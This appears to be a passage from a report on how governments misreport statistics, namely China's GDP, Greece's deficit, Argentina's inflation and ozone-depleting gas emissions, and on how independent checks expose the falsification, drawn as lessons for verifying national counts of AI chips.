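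The inspectors had good reason to distrust Iraq, but its lies were poor evidence of what it still had. Taha's staff gave false answers about anthrax out of fear of Saddam, and to inspectors those answers looked the same as an attempt to hide a weapon. Even Saddam's orders to cooperate could look suspicious. Before the inspectors returned in 2002, his vice president threatened more than 400 scientists with dire consequences if inspectors found anything that could delay the end of sanctions. Such threats would have made scientists with nothing to hide as reluctant to talk as those who were hiding a great deal.

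Iraq could have avoided most of this by letting inspectors watch the destruction in July 1991, but it would have had to admit what it had hidden. A government that scrapped AI chips before joining an agreement would face a milder form of the same choice.

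## China's growth figures and the tests from outside

No inspector visits China to check its GDP, the total value of what an economy produces in a year. Economists who doubt the official growth rate compare it with things that should rise with the economy, such as tax receipts, electricity use and city lights at night.

Most of these comparisons suggest that the official growth rate has been too high since about 2008. The size of the error is much less certain. The most detailed estimates of the error for 2010 to 2016 range from about half a percentage point a year to about two, and some economists think the figures were accurate or even too low.

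### How Beijing arrives at a national figure

Statisticians calculate GDP in two ways that should give the same total. They can add up the "value added" of every industry, which is what its firms sell minus what they buy from other firms. Or they can add up spending on consumption and on investment in things like factories and roads, plus exports minus imports.

In China, local statistical bureaus collect most of the raw data. They are formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) in Beijing, but local governments fund them and decide which of their staff to promote. Since the late 1990s the Communist Party has judged local officials partly on economic growth. Provincial leaders therefore have a strong reason to want a high growth figure, and until a 2019 reform they also controlled the offices that calculated it.

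Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, compared the sum of the provinces' GDP with the national total. In the mid-1990s the provinces' sum was 4% to 6% below the national figure. It overtook the national figure in 2003, and from 2006 to 2017 it was about 5% higher. The National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) recalculated GDP from the underlying company surveys, economic censuses and records of such things as land sales, vehicle registrations and foreign trade, rather than simply adding up the provincial reports.

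In 2016 the provinces' investment figures added up to about 13% of GDP more than the national investment figure, while their consumption figures matched the national one. Investment is easy to inflate because the figures come from local governments' own lists of projects, which nobody audits. Factory output is harder to inflate because it has to agree with companies' accounts. To make total spending match output, the local bureaus entered whatever net exports were needed, without any trade data. This put the provinces' net exports about 8% of GDP below the national figure, so their combined GDP exceeded national GDP by 5%.

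At that time the NBS did not publish corrected figures for individual provinces, possibly to avoid embarrassing their leaders. The party secretaries of the most important regions sit in the Politburo and far outrank the head of the NBS. Beginning with the accounts for 2019, the NBS took over calculating provincial GDP, and the provinces' total no longer exceeds the national figure. The bureau also has its own reason to avoid a low national figure, because the premier announces a growth target every year.

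### Comparing output with tax receipts

The 5% markdown is evidence that the NBS distrusted the provinces, but it does not show whether the markdown was large enough. Chen and colleagues tested this with the value-added tax, which China charged on nearly all industrial output at a standard rate of 17% until 2018. If industrial output grows by 8%, receipts from the tax should also grow by about 8%. Local governments had little reason to exaggerate these receipts, because until 2016 they owed Beijing 75% of whatever they reported.

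Tax receipts from industry grew by about 5.3% a year between 2009 and 2016, but official industrial output grew about 3.4 points faster. Industry makes up roughly a third of the economy, so using the tax figure instead lowers GDP growth by about 1.1 points a year. Making the same correction for wholesale and retail trade increases the reduction to 1.5 points. Lower output with unchanged consumption and exports implies less investment, and therefore less construction, which brings the total reduction to about 1.8 points a year for 2010 to 2016. An earlier version by Chen and colleagues, which the Brookings Institution still summarizes on its website, gives 1.7 points for 2008 to 2016.

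Including inflation, official growth averaged 11.5% a year, and corrected growth averaged about 9.7%. After removing inflation with the official price indexes, the economists calculated that the official figure for the size of the economy in 2016 was about 13% too high.

In 2007 large industrial firms reported more value added in company surveys than the NBS reported for all of industry, which also covers small firms and the self-employed. The bureau must have cut the large firms' figures, but after that year it restricted researchers' access to the data, which made its corrections harder to check.

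The tax comparison has a weakness, because China changed its tax treatment of exports around the 2008 financial crisis, so industry could have recovered without receipts keeping pace. David Dollar, an economist who commented on the study when it appeared, thought this might explain part of the gap. Chang-Tai Hsieh, one of its four authors, replied that the study used tax receipts before export rebates were deducted, and that exemptions took the form of rebates. Dollar, however, was referring to special zones where some exporters owed no tax.

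As a second method, the study measured how each province's industrial output had moved with electricity use, rail freight, trade, national taxes and night lights between 2000 and 2007, when the researchers believed exaggeration was milder. They then used later values of these indicators to predict what output should have been. Dollar compared the tax method with the version of this prediction that leaves out taxes and lights.

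| Years | Overstatement by the tax method (points a year) | Overstatement by the prediction method (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 3.3 | −0.4 |
| 2012–2016 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2010–2016 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Nearly all the disagreement between the methods is about 2010 and 2011, when the changes in export taxes would have mattered most. Data on electricity, freight and trade do not confirm the sharp slowdown that the tax receipts imply, so the headline estimate that growth was overstated by 1.8 points a year is probably too high. Dollar thought the robust finding was an overstatement of about 1 point a year.

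The prediction method underestimates the gap if the provinces were already exaggerating before 2008, because its forecasts include that exaggeration. Its estimates also depend heavily on which output is predicted. When Chen and colleagues predicted all of GDP instead of industrial output alone, the gap for 2015 was more than five points. They did not trust that result, because China's service sector was growing quickly and services use little electricity or rail freight.

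### Provinces that admitted false figures

Some local governments later admitted they had exaggerated their GDP. In Liaoning, an industrial province in the northeast, and in Inner Mongolia, the authorities arrested leaders for corruption and also accused them of overstating GDP. The local bureaus then issued new figures, which put Liaoning's GDP for 2016 about 22% below its official figure for the year before, and Inner Mongolia's for 2017 about 11% below. The port city of Tianjin conceded that one of its districts had inflated its own GDP, but said this had not affected the city's total. When the NBS took over the provincial calculations, it cut Tianjin's GDP for 2018 sharply.

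The tax method had identified both provinces as overstating their GDP, though its estimates for 2015, about 9% for Liaoning and 15% for Inner Mongolia, did not match the amounts they admitted. The officials who inflated the figures had gained by doing so, but the confessions may not be accurate either. Wei Xiong, another economist who commented on the study, pointed out that they usually came from new leaders who had replaced disgraced ones, and that admitting to a smaller economy helped these new leaders get more money from Beijing.

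Xiong also noted that these regions had admitted to inflating their tax revenues, which the tax method assumes nobody would do. If false tax receipts were common, GDP would have been overstated by more than the method shows.

Guangdong and Zhejiang, two rich coastal provinces, showed no sign of exaggeration in the tax comparison, and some commentators suspected that fast-growing provinces underreported to send less tax to Beijing. Dollar traced much of the distortion to ten provinces in the northeast and the interior.

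### Measuring growth by night lights

The figures for taxes, electricity and freight also come from the Chinese government, but satellites provide an independent estimate of growth. From 1992 to 2013, American military weather satellites recorded how bright each part of the world was at night. Light tends to grow with the economy because people light more homes, streets and workplaces as they grow richer, and a government would find this light very hard to fake.

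Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used these records to compare democracies with autocracies. A simplified form of his equation is:

reported GDP growth = a + (b × growth in light) + (c × growth in light × A)

Here A runs from 0 for the freest countries to 1 for the most authoritarian, based on ratings by Freedom House, an American organization. The slope b is how much GDP growth a free country reports for each 1% of growth in light, and c is the extra growth an autocracy reports for the same increase. If every government were equally honest, and light followed the economy in the same way everywhere, c would be zero. The full equation also allows for lasting differences between countries and for good and bad years worldwide.

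Suppose b is 0.3 and c is 0.105. When light grows by 10%, a free country reports growth of 3%, and the most authoritarian country reports 4.05%, which is 35% higher.

In a study of 184 countries, Martinez found that autocracies overstated their yearly growth by about 35%. An autocracy whose economy grew by 5% would therefore report 6.75%, and one that reported 5% would really have grown by about 3.7%. The error compounds, so over the 21 years of satellite data an economy growing at 5% a year would almost triple, but it would almost quadruple according to its reported figures.

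The slope could be steeper without any exaggeration if autocracies have different kinds of economies, in which the same growth produces less light. Martinez still found a steeper slope in autocracies after allowing for many differences between countries, including economic structure and level of development, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

The timing of the exaggeration is stronger evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Martinez reported that the gap widened in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country stopped qualifying for foreign aid. A country that receives aid because it is poor has a reason to keep its reported income down until the aid ends. A difference in economic structure would be unlikely to come and go at those times.

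Martinez also divided GDP into its parts and found the excess concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot check. It did not appear in international trade, where a false figure would conflict with the trading partner's customs records. He described these results in an interview, the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022).

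Martinez studied autocracies in general, but China's accounts fit this pattern. The NBS calculates national net exports from customs data, and the provinces' largest exaggerations were in investment. If governments treat chips as they treat GDP, a compute inventory should be more reliable for imported chips than for chips the country makes itself.

### What lights miss, and studies that disagree

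Night lights are a crude measure of economic growth. The older satellites could not register further increases in places that were already very bright, so a city center could double its output without appearing to change. Light can also miss growth in services, because a bank can earn far more without switching on more lights. By the official figures, services rose from 43% of China's economy in 2007 to about 52% in 2017. For both reasons, measured light may have grown more slowly than the Chinese economy, which would make accurate statistics look inflated.

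This objection does limited damage to Martinez's comparison, because rich democracies have the largest service sectors and many of the brightest cities, so the same flaws should make them look dishonest too. It is a serious problem for using lights to correct one country's figures. Martinez's 35% is an average, so it does not show that China exaggerated by that amount.

Huber and Mayoral (2024), in *Economic Development in Pixels*, questioned night lights more generally, arguing that their errors are systematic and can bias a result in either direction. They used machine learning to estimate consumption in 10-kilometer squares of sub-Saharan Africa. When they reran two well-known studies with those estimates instead of lights, the conclusions of both reversed. This evidence does not directly refute comparisons between whole countries, where many local errors may cancel out.

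Other researchers have found less wrong with China's figures. In *Is China Fudging Its Figures?* (2015), John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared Chinese GDP with other countries' records of their exports to China. The official figures followed this outside measure more closely after 2008 than before, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who thought the figures became less accurate at about that time. Both findings could be true, because a test based on ups and downs cannot detect figures that are always too high by the same amount.

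*China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017), by Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, starts from an index named after Li Keqiang, who followed Liaoning's economy through electricity use, rail freight and bank loans when he was the province's party secretary. The paper uses night lights to decide how much weight each indicator should get, and its results are consistent with growth above the official rate. Yingyao Hu and Jiaxiong Yao also used night lights, but no Chinese data, and found that the official figures overstated growth. Their estimate of the overstatement was roughly double that of Chen and colleagues, as the economist Jonathan Wright noted in discussing the Brookings study. Studies using the same satellite records have therefore reached opposite conclusions about China, which suggests that the choice of model matters at least as much as the data.

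Price indexes add further uncertainty. Official growth after inflation has been very smooth, while growth before inflation has varied a good deal. Eswar Prasad, an economist at the same discussion, took this as a sign that something was wrong with the inflation figures. But he also thought China might be undercounting its services, and recalled that an earlier revision of the service survey had added a few percentage points to GDP.

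### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The gap between official and outside figures seems to have grown since 2021, when China's property market collapsed. The best-known critic is Rhodium Group, an American research firm that has questioned the statistics for more than a decade. Its *China's Economy* (2025) puts growth in 2025 at about half the official rate.

| Year | Official growth | Rhodium's estimate |
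|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3% | Below zero |
| 2023 | About 5% | 1.5% to 2.0% at best |
| 2024 | 5.0% | 2.4% to 2.8% |
| 2025 | 5.2% (first three quarters) | 2.5% to 3.0% |
| 2026 | 4.6% (first three quarters) | 1% to 2.5% (forecast) |

Rhodium Group calculated that these differences had made China's economy about 11% smaller in 2025 than the official figure. Its report *After the Fall* says some Chinese economists it spoke to also thought growth had been overstated, by three percentage points a year for three years.

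Rhodium estimates each kind of spending separately. For 2025 it credited household consumption with 1.7 points of growth, net exports with 1.7, and government consumption with about 0.4. These add up to 3.8 points, but Rhodium estimated total growth at 2.5% to 3.0%, which implies that falling investment reduced growth by about a point. The official accounts showed investment still adding 0.9 points in the third quarter. But a separate official series, for spending on fixed assets such as buildings and machinery, fell by 11% between July and November compared with a year earlier. The two series are defined differently, notably in how they treat land and second-hand equipment, but Rhodium doubted that this could explain such a large gap.

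This is a good reason to distrust the official growth rate, but Rhodium's estimate is not independent, because Rhodium builds most of its figures from other Chinese statistics. Local governments have also inflated the fixed-asset series more than any other. If officials removed some old exaggeration from it in 2025, it would have fallen faster than actual investment, and Rhodium's estimate would be too low. That is at least possible, since in December 2025 *People's Daily* quoted Xi Jinping urging local officials to stop inflating growth to win promotion.

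The government set a 2026 growth target of 4.5% to 5%, its lowest in decades, according to AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts*. Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026) gives official growth of 4.3% in the second quarter and 4.5% in the third. The NBS was evidently willing to publish a quarter below target, although growth over the first nine months was within the range.

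Rhodium predicted growth of only 1% to 2.5% for the year, according to New Kerala's *China's Real GDP Growth May Be Half Official Target, Report Warns*. Some of the conditions behind that forecast have since changed. Rhodium expected imports to stay weak, but they rose by 22.3% in the first nine months. A global energy shock probably raised their price. Rhodium also argued that no economy had ever grown by 5% through years of falling prices. By Xinhua's figures, output in current prices was about 5.6% higher than a year earlier, which implies that prices were rising again by about 1%.

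China Daily's *GDP robust despite some headwinds* (2026) reported in July that the World Bank forecast 4.4% growth for 2026. This is close to the official figures but provides little independent support for them, because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) use China's official data to make their forecasts. Beijing also presses forecasters to be more optimistic. When the IMF predicted that growth would slow to 3.3% by 2029, China's representative at the fund recommended that its staff fully analyze the "upside factors".

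### Does Beijing know the true figure?

Rhodium Group's *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* (2025) argues that China's leaders do not keep a separate, accurate growth rate for themselves: "Beijing does not have a second set of economic books." The leaders probably see some data that the public does not. But calculating GDP takes an enormous amount of work, and Rhodium thinks it very unlikely that a second office repeats it in secret. It believes the leaders know that growth is slower than the official rate, because they have cut interest rates and approved extra spending as if in a crisis. But it thinks they have little idea how much slower.

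Outsiders cannot confirm this, though there is some evidence for it. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, followed rail freight and electricity in Liaoning, which he would hardly have needed to do if he had had a reliable GDP figure. Prasad recalled a senior Chinese official who worried about the statistics, so he calculated his own and presented them to the State Council, China's cabinet. His figures differed significantly from the official ones. Two weeks later the NBS wrote to tell him that no other institution could legally collect GDP data.

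China's rulers have also believed false reports from below. During the famine of 1959 to 1961, local leaders exaggerated their grain harvests to support Mao Zedong's plans. As a result, the state took too much grain from the countryside, exported some of it, and sent no relief for the first two years. Xiong, who has studied the famine, does not expect anything like it to happen again, because Beijing now has many other sources of information.

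If Rhodium is right, China's growth figures differ from most of the false arms declarations because nobody has calculated the true number. The Soviet officials who concealed germ weapons knew what they were concealing, so a defector or an archive could reveal it, but no archive in Beijing would contain China's true growth rate. China's provincial and national coal figures have also conflicted. If Beijing added up a national compute total from the reports of local officials whom it rewarded for building data centers, it might likewise declare a false figure without knowing the right one.

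## Greece's deficit and Argentina's inflation

Greece and Argentina each sent false figures to an international body that eventually objected, whereas no such body has formally rejected China's growth figures. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found false figures in Greece's deficit reports in 2004, then accepted more false figures in 2009. Argentina reported its inflation to the IMF, which censured it in 2013, six years after the government took control of the price index.

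### A limit of 3%

EU governments have agreed to keep their yearly deficits, the amount by which spending exceeds revenue, at or below 3% of GDP. A country had to meet this limit to adopt the euro, and a euro member that stays above it can face fines. Governments report their deficits to Eurostat twice a year, so a finance minister with a true deficit of 4% has a strong reason to report 3%.

In March 2004 Greece reported deficits of 2.0%, 1.4%, 1.4% and 1.7% of GDP for 2000 to 2003. A new government, elected that month, ordered an audit. By September the figures were 4.1%, 3.7%, 3.7% and 4.6%, all above the EU's 3% limit. The largest correction in most years was for military equipment. Greece had assured Eurostat that it recorded all deliveries, but the deliveries were secret and officials had recorded only a small part of them. Eurostat also revised the 1999 deficit, on which Greece had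 qualified for the euro, to 3.4%.

### From 3.7% to 15.4%

Much the same thing happened after the election of October 2009, when the socialists under George Papandreou replaced the conservative New Democracy party.

| Date | Deficit for 2009 (% of GDP) | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 3.7 | The old government's plan |
| 21 October 2009 | 12.5 | The new government's forecast |
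| January 2010 | 12.7 | A revised forecast |
| 22 April 2010 | 13.6 | The first result for the full year |
| 15 November 2010 | 15.4 | The result after Eurostat checked the accounts |

In April Eurostat warned that the estimate of Greece's 2009 deficit might rise by a further 0.3 to 0.5 points. It then left Greece out of its October release while it examined the underlying accounts, and the final increase was 1.8 points. The estimate of Greece's debt also rose, from 115% of GDP to 126.8%, according to City A.M.'s *Greece’s 2009 deficit is revised up for third time* (2010). Later revisions have changed the 2009 deficit by only a few tenths of a point.

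The 3.7% figure was a plan, which Eurostat does not check, so the gap between it and 15.4% does not measure how much Greece lied. A recession cut tax revenue that year, and the government overspent before the election. The public wage bill alone exceeded its target by 0.7% of GDP, according to the Council of the European Union (2010).

The 2008 deficit is a better test, because the year was over when Greece first reported the figure. Greece reported a deficit of 5.0% of GDP in April 2009, then revised it to 5.6% on 2 October and 7.7% on 21 October. Eurostat's figure in November 2010 was 9.4%.

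### How officials lowered the figure

The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) went through the 2008 accounts item by item. The finance ministry's debt division had correctly calculated €495 million of interest that Greece owed but had not yet paid, but the ministry's General Accounting Office reported €45 million. The same office counted €300 million moved between government accounts as revenue, along with €210 million the government had received for canceling swaps, which are contracts to exchange future payments. The national statistics service left out about €1 billion of the €3.3 billion in unpaid bills that hospitals had reported for 2005 to 2008.

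The Commission called all of these deliberate misreporting. The first three add up to €960 million, or 0.4% of GDP. The reported 2008 deficit rose by €6.3 billion, or 2.6% of GDP, between April and 21 October, so the Commission showed clear deception for only a modest part of the increase. It attributed other parts to error or poor bookkeeping, or left their cause open.

The new government's corrections were also questionable. The largest was €2.5 billion of extra hospital debt, which the finance ministry ordered the statistics service to record in 2008. The ministry offered no evidence that the debt belonged to that year, and the service objected. A high deficit for 2008 did the new government little harm, because its opponents had been in office that year. The head of the statistics service repeatedly told Eurostat that month that politicians were interfering with the figures.

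The best-known device reduced Greece's recorded debt. In 2001 Greece arranged currency swaps with the American bank Goldman Sachs at exchange rates that did not match the market. For example, if Greece owed dollars worth €10 billion and the swap converted them at an invented rate that valued them at €9 billion, its recorded debt would fall by €1 billion. Greece then repaid the difference over many years through another contract, so the bank had in effect made a loan that did not appear in the debt figures. *Greek Debt Crisis* (Balzli, 2010) described the arrangement as a legal way around EU rules.

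The swaps hid several billion euros of debt, but Greece had already joined the euro by then, so they did not help it get in. Eurostat said it learned of them only in early 2010. Central Banking's *Eurostat continues to deny knowledge of Greece-Goldman swaps* (2011) points out that the magazine *Risk* wrote about the transaction in 2003, and that a Goldman official testified that Eurostat had known.

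### Why the warnings failed

Eurostat visited Greece ten times between 2004 and 2009 and published five reservations about its data, more than for any other country. Its missions in 2008 led Greece to raise its reported deficit for 2007 from 2.8%, just inside the limit, to 3.5%. But in April 2009 Eurostat accepted Greece's figure of 5.0% for 2008.

Eurostat depended on the government it was checking. When it asked about hospital debts, Greece sent official documents from its health ministry certifying the amounts it had reported. The European Commission acknowledged that EU rules assumed good faith and did not provide for fraud. Eurostat had almost no power over the hospitals and ministries that supplied the data. After the 2004 scandal, the Commission had asked for regular monitoring visits to every member state and a general right to information. The member governments, which would have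 been inspected, agreed only to exceptional visits that stayed within the "purely statistical domain".

Ignoring a warning also had few consequences for Greece, because a reservation was only a note in a press release. The Commission had begun legal proceedings in 2004 but closed them in 2007 because Greece had dealt with the specific faults. Greece had also carried out most of a plan to improve its methods. The Commission concluded that even full compliance with that plan would not have prevented the deliberate misreporting of 2009.

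EU governments gave Eurostat stronger powers in July 2010. Where it sees a significant risk, it can now examine the accounts of central, regional and local government bodies and of social security funds, and national audit authorities must help. The European Commission's *On the quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010* (2011) covers the amended regulation. A 2011 law introduced fines of up to 0.2% of GDP for euro countries that misreport their deficit or debt deliberately or through serious negligence. The EU fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had kept health spending out of its accounts, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 over debts in the province of Salzburg. Both fines were small for a national budget, but they show that Eurostat's checks now reach regional accounts.

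### What first digits can reveal

Could anyone have spotted the false Greek figures without seeing the accounts? Auditors sometimes use a pattern called Benford's law. In many collections of real figures, more numbers begin with 1 than with any other digit, and the fewest begin with 9. The expected share for a first digit d is:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This gives about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. Growth helps explain the pattern. A debt of €1 billion that grows by 10% a year takes more than seven years to reach €2 billion, and its first digit is 1 until then. At the same rate, it grows from €9 billion to €10 billion in only about 13 months.

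People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly than they are spread in real data. If a ministry submits 200 figures, about 60 should begin with 1 and about nine should begin with 9. If only 35 begin with 1 and 25 begin with 9, an auditor has a reason to ask for the invoices.

Bernhard Rauch and colleagues (2011), in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*, tested the figures that EU countries sent to Eurostat between 1999 and 2009 against Benford's law. Among the euro countries, Greece's data departed furthest from it. But the paper appeared after the scandal, so it did not show that the test would have picked out Greece in advance. Belgium's data also fitted poorly, although nobody has uncovered a comparable fraud there.

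Some country always comes last in such a ranking. If a test wrongly flags 5% of honest countries, it will flag one or two of 27 on average, even when all are honest. Real figures can also depart from the pattern for innocent reasons, such as fixed prices or legal limits on payments.

Passing the test is weak evidence of honesty too. A government that cut every figure by a tenth would leave the overall pattern of first digits almost unchanged. The test could not have caught some of the false Greek entries, because the first digit stayed the same. The accounting office wrote €45 million instead of €495 million, and the statistics service lowered its adjustment for EU grants from €1,636 million to €1,450 million.

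### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

In 2010 Greece replaced its discredited statistics service with a new authority, ELSTAT, headed by Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist from the IMF. He sent Eurostat the 15.4% figure that November. Ten months later prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into him.

The most serious charge against Georgiou was that he had inflated the deficit. According to Greek Reporter, former members of ELSTAT's board had made the accusation, and some in New Democracy believed that his figure had pushed the country deeper into austerity. Eurostat had accepted the figure after its own checks. Appeals judges cleared Georgiou three times. The Supreme Court overturned the first two decisions, and the third, in 2019, ended that case (Xafa, 2025, *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*).

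Prosecutors also accused him of breach of duty for sending the figures without first putting them to a board vote. The European Statistics Code of Practice makes the head of a statistics office solely responsible for deciding methods and the content and timing of releases. A court acquitted him in December 2016, but in 2017 an appeals court gave him a two-year suspended sentence. Another court found him liable that year for "simple slander", which Amstat News (2023) explains can consist of true statements that damage someone's reputation.

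The European Court of Human Rights ruled in March 2023 that Georgiou's trial for breach of duty had been unfair. The Greek Supreme Court reopened the case and annulled his conviction in August 2026, after he had spent 15 years defending a figure that was essentially correct. The Supreme Court found that the appeals court had misinterpreted and misapplied the law, according to *Τέλος σε έναν δικαστικό εφιάλτη* (2026), a column in the newspaper *Ta Nea*. The column blames the political right for the prosecution, but the cases continued under governments of both left and right.

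### Argentina's price index

Early in 2007 Argentina's government replaced Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics institute, INDEC. She had refused to give the commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, the names of the shops where her staff collected prices.

A low official inflation rate helped the government in that year's presidential election. It also saved money, because Argentina had issued bonds whose payments rose with the official index. But understating inflation also tends to overstate real growth, which economists find by subtracting inflation from the growth in the value of output. Argentina had issued other securities that paid investors when growth passed a threshold. In 2023 an English court ordered it to pay holders about €1.3 billion, in a dispute over how it had calculated growth for 2013.

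The economist Alberto Cavallo estimated Argentina's inflation independently, using software that recorded the price of every product on a large supermarket's website each day. He combined the price changes using the weights of an ordinary price index. In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), he reported that prices had risen by about 20% a year between October 2007 and March 2011, while the official rate was about 8%. At those rates, prices would have risen by nearly 90% over the period, compared with an official increase of about 30%.

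Cavallo's index used online prices from one supermarket, which left out rents, bus fares and haircuts, so it might have exaggerated inflation. He applied the same method to Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, where his indexes stayed close to the official ones. A bias in online prices would probably have appeared there too. Several Argentine provinces kept their own price indexes and also reported much higher inflation than INDEC.

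In 2011 Moreno fined private consultancies 500,000 pesos each for publishing their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, then began announcing the consultancies' average each month.

The IMF requires its members to supply accurate data. On 1 February 2013 it censured Argentina for failing to do so, the first time it had censured any country. It could next have banned Argentina from borrowing, then removed its voting rights and finally expelled it. But Argentina had repaid its IMF loans in 2006 and was not asking for more, so a ban on borrowing was a weak threat. Argentina introduced a new price index in 2014, which showed higher inflation at first, but the official figures soon fell below private estimates again.

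Mauricio Macri won the presidency in late 2015 and put Jorge Todesca, one of the economists Moreno had fined, in charge of INDEC. Todesca suspended the index and published a rebuilt one in June 2016. The IMF lifted its censure that November. In 2024 an Argentine court gave Moreno a three-year suspended sentence for manipulating the data.

### Audit powers and independent statisticians

The Greek revisions suggest that access to accounts made the figures more accurate. Eurostat had expected to add at most half a percentage point to the 2009 deficit, but after examining the accounts it added more than three times that. Greece had also changed its government, created a new statistics office and taken emergency loans from lenders who wanted reliable figures, so the improvement cannot be credited to the audit powers alone. In Argentina, outsiders without such powers established that the inflation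 index was false, but they could not make the government correct it.

Protecting statisticians can help prevent or expose political interference. Moreno could not easily control the index while Bevacqua kept the list of shops secret, and complaints from the head of Greece's statistics service gave Eurostat an early warning. But an independent statistician can still publish a false total if the ministries that supply the data lie. Greece's €45 million interest figure, for example, was already wrong when it reached the statistics service.

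A national office that counted AI chips would have both problems. Its director would need protection from ministers who disliked the total, and someone would need the right to check company and ministry reports against purchase records and the machines themselves. If the director correctly reported more chips than a treaty allowed, the government might treat the figure as an act against the state, as Greek prosecutors did with the deficit figure Georgiou reported.

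## Banned and restricted gases: CFC-11 and HFC-23

Eurostat had to check Greece's figures against documents from Greek ministries, but scientists can check national reports on industrial gases without governments' help, because the gases spread around the world and anyone with a good enough instrument can measure them. In 2018 such measurements indicated that somebody was making CFC-11, which no country still reported making. Much of it came from eastern China, and within about two years emissions fell back to their earlier level.

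The same kind of measurement shows that the world emits far more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than governments report. That gap opened in 2015, and nobody had explained it by late 2026.

### What governments report under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has joined, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each year governments tell the treaty's secretariat, part of the UN Environment Programme, how much of each listed chemical they made, imported and exported. Ministries collect the figures from companies, and the treaty has no inspectors of its own.

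Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were among the first chemicals on the list. Governments' reports indicated that production had ended by the start of 2010, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's (NOAA) *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021). In 2016 the members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These do not harm ozone but warm the climate. The amendment also requires countries to report their HFC-23 emissions from certain chemical plants and to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable".

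### The one-box calculation

To estimate the world's emissions of a gas, scientists can treat the atmosphere as a single well-mixed box. The gas already in it breaks down slowly, so emissions must both replace what breaks down and account for any rise:

emissions = yearly rise in the amount aloft + (amount aloft ÷ lifetime)

The lifetime is the average time that a molecule survives. If it is 50 years, about a fiftieth of the gas disappears each year.

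HFC-23 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 228 years. Its concentration averaged 36.8 parts per trillion in 2023, up 0.97 from 2022, according to *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, a report by the treaty's scientific panel (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025). Each part per trillion corresponds to about 12,400 tonnes of HFC-23 in the atmosphere.

| Step | Calculation | Thousand tonnes |
|---|---|---|
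| Amount aloft | 36.8 × 12.4 | 456 |
| Yearly rise | 0.97 × 12.4 | 12.0 |
| Yearly breakdown | 456 ÷ 228 | 2.0 |
| Emissions in 2023 | 12.0 + 2.0 | 14.0 |

Montzka and colleagues estimated 14.2 ± 0.7 thousand tonnes, using a model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes. Here and below, ± gives one standard deviation, so the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying in the range.

This method applies production accounting to the atmosphere. It works well for HFC-23 because most of the estimate comes from the yearly rise, which instruments measure directly. A 20% error in the gas's atmospheric lifetime would change the estimate by only about 500 tonnes. A satellite that measures HFC-23 higher up has recorded almost the same yearly rise as the ground stations.

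CFC-11 emissions are harder to estimate. The gas lasts only about 52 years in the atmosphere, so nearly 2% of it breaks down each year, and a small error in the lifetime changes the emissions estimate considerably. Global emissions in 2019 were 52 ± 10 thousand tonnes, with most of the uncertainty coming from the lifetime. But the same error affects every year alike, so scientists know the changes from year to year better than the totals.

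### Tracing a gas to a region

The one-box calculation gives a total for the world. To find out where the gas came from, scientists use atmospheric inversion, which works backward from concentrations to emissions.

Researchers begin with measurements from a station near the suspected source. The one at Gosan, on South Korea's Jeju island, sometimes receives clean ocean air and sometimes air that has recently passed over China. The clean air gives a baseline, and the polluted air contains more of the gas.

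A computer model of the winds then shows where the polluted air had been. For a station in Hawaii, scientists released 100,000 simulated parcels of air in such a model and followed them backward in time for up to 30 days. The longer the parcels spend near the ground over a region, the more that region's emissions affect the station. For example, if the model predicts that each thousand tonnes a region emits per year will raise the concentration in its plumes by 0.5 parts per trillion, and the station records a rise of 6, the region is emitting about 12 thousand tonnes a year.

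Wind data and instruments are imperfect, so scientists combine this result with a prior estimate, their best guess before looking at the measurements. They weight each figure by one divided by the square of its uncertainty. If the prior is 5 ± 3 and the measurements imply 12 ± 2, the weights are 1/9 and 1/4, and the combined estimate is about 9.8 ± 1.7. A real inversion does this for many regions at once.

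The result can depend on the prior, especially where measurements are sparse. To test this for CFC-11, researchers ran four inversion systems, first with the prior emissions spread evenly over the land and then in proportion to population, and got consistent results. They reported figures only for eastern China, home to about 35% of the country's people, because winds seldom carry a clear enough signal from other regions to the stations.

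### The return of CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, so emissions continued after production stopped. Those emissions should have declined, making the concentration in the air fall faster each year.

In May 2018 a team led by NOAA chemist Stephen Montzka reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 the concentration fell by only about 0.4% a year, although nearly 2% of the gas was breaking down each year. The difference between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a source in the north. In Hawaii, CFC-11 concentrations had also begun to rise and fall each autumn with those of other industrial gases from East Asia.

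A year later Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues used data from Gosan and a Japanese station to trace part of the increase to eastern China. The region had been emitting about 7,000 extra tonnes a year since 2013, mainly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. These extra emissions were at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

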